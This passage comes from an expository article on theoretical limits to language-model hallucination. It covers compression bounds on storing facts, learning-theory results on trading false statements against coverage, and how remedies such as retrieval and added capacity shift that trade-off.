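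Moving the threshold cannot exceed the limit, because R covers the information in all the scores and a threshold adds no information about which claims are true. A threshold also cannot always reach the values in the table. In Guo and Li's best solution for the logarithmic loss, the accepted false claims have the same score as the true ones, so any threshold accepts both or neither. Rejecting half of the accepted claims at random would lower recall to 50% and the share of false claims that are accepted to 0.0034, about 300 times the minimum for that level of recall. To get near the minimum, the model would have to learn fewer facts more precisely.

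Good calibration doesn't remove the problem either. Xu and colleagues show that if a model's scores match the true probabilities, accepting only claims that score at least 0.9 guarantees at least 90% precision. It doesn't guarantee any recall, because there may be no claims with scores that high.

### Facts never seen and facts stored too coarsely

A model may get a fact wrong because it never saw it, or because it saw it but did not store it precisely enough. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate these two kinds of error. In their model there are N questions, each with K equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to M of them, stores what it can in B bits, and then has to answer every question. Its error rate is at least

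(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second part covers questions the learner never saw, where it can only guess. The first covers those it saw. Here δ is the lowest possible error rate with r = B/M bits per fact, and it satisfies

r = log₂ K − h₂(δ) − δ log₂(K − 1)

where h₂ is the binary entropy in bits. With ten possible answers, storing a fact exactly takes 3.32 bits. For 5,000 questions and 160 bits of memory, the paper calculates these minimum error rates:

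| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Wrong on facts seen | Wrong on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

Seeing more facts lowers the overall error rate but makes each stored fact less reliable. By storing all 2,000 facts in the last row coarsely, the learner gets about 426 right. It would get only about 244 right if it stored 50 of them at 3.2 bits each and guessed the other 1,950.

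The choice changes if the learner may decline to answer. With 50 well-stored facts, it could give about 49 right answers and at most one wrong one, and decline the rest. With coarse storage, it gives 426 right answers and 1,574 wrong ones, and cannot distinguish them. A test that counts only right answers therefore favors coarse storage, just as it favors guessing.

Wang, Xu and Guo looked for the same pattern in real models by fine-tuning them on random pairs of names and numbers. With a fixed number of added parameters, the models made more errors on the facts they had been taught as the number of facts grew. With more added parameters, errors began to rise at a larger number of facts. On names the models had never seen, the error rate stayed near 90%, as expected from guessing among ten answers. When the question was reworded, recall became unreliable at a smaller number of facts. The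 number of added parameters is only a rough stand-in for B, so these results support the direction of the effect the theory predicts but do not test its numerical predictions.

### What true examples leave open

Another line of theory finds a conflict between avoiding false statements and covering the true ones, even with unlimited memory and computing power. A learner is given true statements from an unknown set, along with a possibly infinite list of candidate sets that includes the unknown one. It must write new true statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner can always reach a point after which it writes no false ones. Their method does this by becoming more and more cautious, so it may cover very little of the true set.

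Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that if true examples alone cannot eventually identify the right candidate on a list, a learner cannot avoid false statements and still be able to write every true one it has not seen. True examples are insufficient in this way for most lists of interest. The proof covers any system that writes one token at a time, including current language models.

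Suppose, for example, that the statements are whole numbers. Either every number is true, or the only true ones are the powers of two and all numbers up to some unknown limit. The learner has seen 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 16 and 32. If the limit is 5, writing 6 would be a hallucination. But if every number is true, a learner that writes only powers of two will leave out almost every true number. The learner cannot find out which case holds by seeing more true examples, because the limit could always be just above the numbers seen so far.

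In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recount their earlier proof that a learner can eventually stop making false statements and still write half of the true ones, counted from the top of a ranking. In the example, the learner can write powers of two and, each time it sees a new number that isn't a power of two, risk writing the smallest number not yet used. If there is a limit, it eventually stops seeing such numbers, so it makes only a finite number of mistakes. If there isn't, it writes about half of all numbers. Even if it knew the right set from the start, it couldn't be sure of writing more than half, because the examples may reveal the other half first.

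Average coverage of one half can hide large gaps, so Kleinberg and Wei also consider statements arranged so that related ones are close together. For some lists of candidates, every learner that eventually stops making false statements must produce almost nothing in arbitrarily large regions. A follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), shows that the best guaranteed coverage of such regions can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the list. If the statements lie along a line, one learner can achieve the best coverage for every candidate, but in two or more dimensions, doing best on one candidate may mean doing worse on another.

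Time limits make the conflict sharper. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) count a true statement only if the learner writes it by a deadline, with earlier deadlines for higher-ranked statements. Under this rule, for some lists, a learner that eventually stops hallucinating cannot be guaranteed any coverage above zero. In the number example, a long run of powers of two would make the learner hold back and miss one deadline after another.

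If the deadlines grow fast enough, allowing false statements at a rate that falls towards zero restores coverage to one half. For example, if the 10th statement is due by step 100 and the 100th by step 10,000, the hallucination rate after t steps can fall no faster than roughly 1/√t. A learner in this setting must make some errors to cover more of the truth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds that some lists require a particular combination of error rate and coverage, but does not settle when accepting more errors allows more coverage.

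These results describe the worst case, in which the examples may come in an unhelpful order, the set of true statements is infinite, and all the examples are true. Breadth also covers everything the learner could ever write, so it is broader than recall on the questions people ask. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the learner also sees false statements labelled as false. In the number example, learning that 6 is false would prove that there is a limit no higher than 5. Preference training with false answers provides some of this information, but it covers only a small share of possible falsehoods.

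### Why generalising produces confident errors

Errors in the random-fact model occur because there is no pattern to use, whereas Wang, Dong and colleagues study errors that occur when there is one. In their theorem about points on a sphere, 99% of the labels in one region are +1, 99% in another are −1, and the labels elsewhere are random. The learner uses kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the training points and typically gives nearby ones more weight. The sign of the output is the predicted label, and its size is the learner's confidence.

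With enough data, a learner that generalises well gives outputs close to +0.98 and −0.98 in the two regions with a pattern and close to 0 elsewhere. A filter that accepts confidence above 0.9, for example, will accept nearly all the learner's answers in those two regions, including the 1% that are wrong.

A learner that gives weight only to training points almost identical to the new one avoids these mistakes, but the filter then declines nearly every new point. In the regions with a pattern, this gives up 99 right answers for each wrong one avoided. If a right answer earns one point, that is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 99 points. For a weaker pattern that is right nine times in ten, like the strongest in the surname experiment, the penalty would have to be more than 9 points.

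The theorem also covers learners that fit every training example exactly, including the exceptions. Such a learner would be right about Elvis Crespo if his birthplace was in its training data, but could be confidently wrong about a singer it had never seen. The theorem therefore proves a conflict for new cases, but doesn't show that a model must generalise worse to recover an exception it has already stored. Wang, Dong and colleagues extend the argument to extremely wide neural networks, which behave much like kernel regression, but language models of ordinary width can learn in other ways.

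### Which remedies change the trade-off?

Real facts have structure, which can make the random-fact limit too pessimistic. Xu and colleagues mention birthdays as facts with many plausible alternatives, but each person has only one, and the question already names the person. By the formula from *The Cost of Compression*, a model with 5 nats for each birthday could get about 90% right, giving about one wrong date for every ten people. If the random-fact limit applied to the 364 wrong dates, a model with the same recall would accept about one wrong date for every person.

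Structure also lets a learner answer several questions from one stored fact. In Wang, Xu and Guo's example with 160 bits and 5,000 questions, a learner that sees 250 unrelated facts gets at least 88.2% of the questions wrong. If each fact determines the answers to ten questions, the minimum falls to 71.6%.

The rules that connect facts take up memory too, however. For a model that recalls every individual fact, Xu and colleagues derive

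memory for rules + memory of which examples appeared in training + (number of facts × ln(1/β)) ≤ total memory

where β is the share of false claims accepted. Suppose a model has 60,000 nats for 10,000 facts. If all of it goes to the facts, each gets 6 nats and β is at least 0.0025. If rules take 10,000 nats, each fact gets 5 and the minimum rises to 0.0067.

Xu and colleagues tested this on small transformers, using invented relations that work like those in a family. For example, if Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, Carol is Alice's grandmother. With the same number of training facts, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than equally large models that had to learn 16 or 256. Larger models learned both rules and facts more easily, and with enough capacity they could recall every fact without accepting any of the false claims tested.

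A model with more capacity can therefore recall more facts without making more false claims. Pruning the training data can have a similar effect on the facts that remain. Guo and Li's analysis also supports further training on important facts, which tends to make a model use more of its memory for them. Retrieval goes further by storing the facts outside the model.

Confidence thresholds, refusal training and deleting doubtful claims mostly prevent errors by giving up some recall. Comparing answers from several models can improve this trade-off because it adds information stored in the other models.

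Weakening a spurious association is different from both. The theorems limit what the best possible model can do, and a real model may do much worse. For example, a model may have stored Crespo's birthplace but still answer "Elton John". A correction that acts only in such cases would replace false answers with correct ones without using more memory.

There is room for such gains, since Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models often fail to recall facts they have stored. None of these theoretical papers measures R for a commercial chatbot, so we can't tell how close current models are to their limits.
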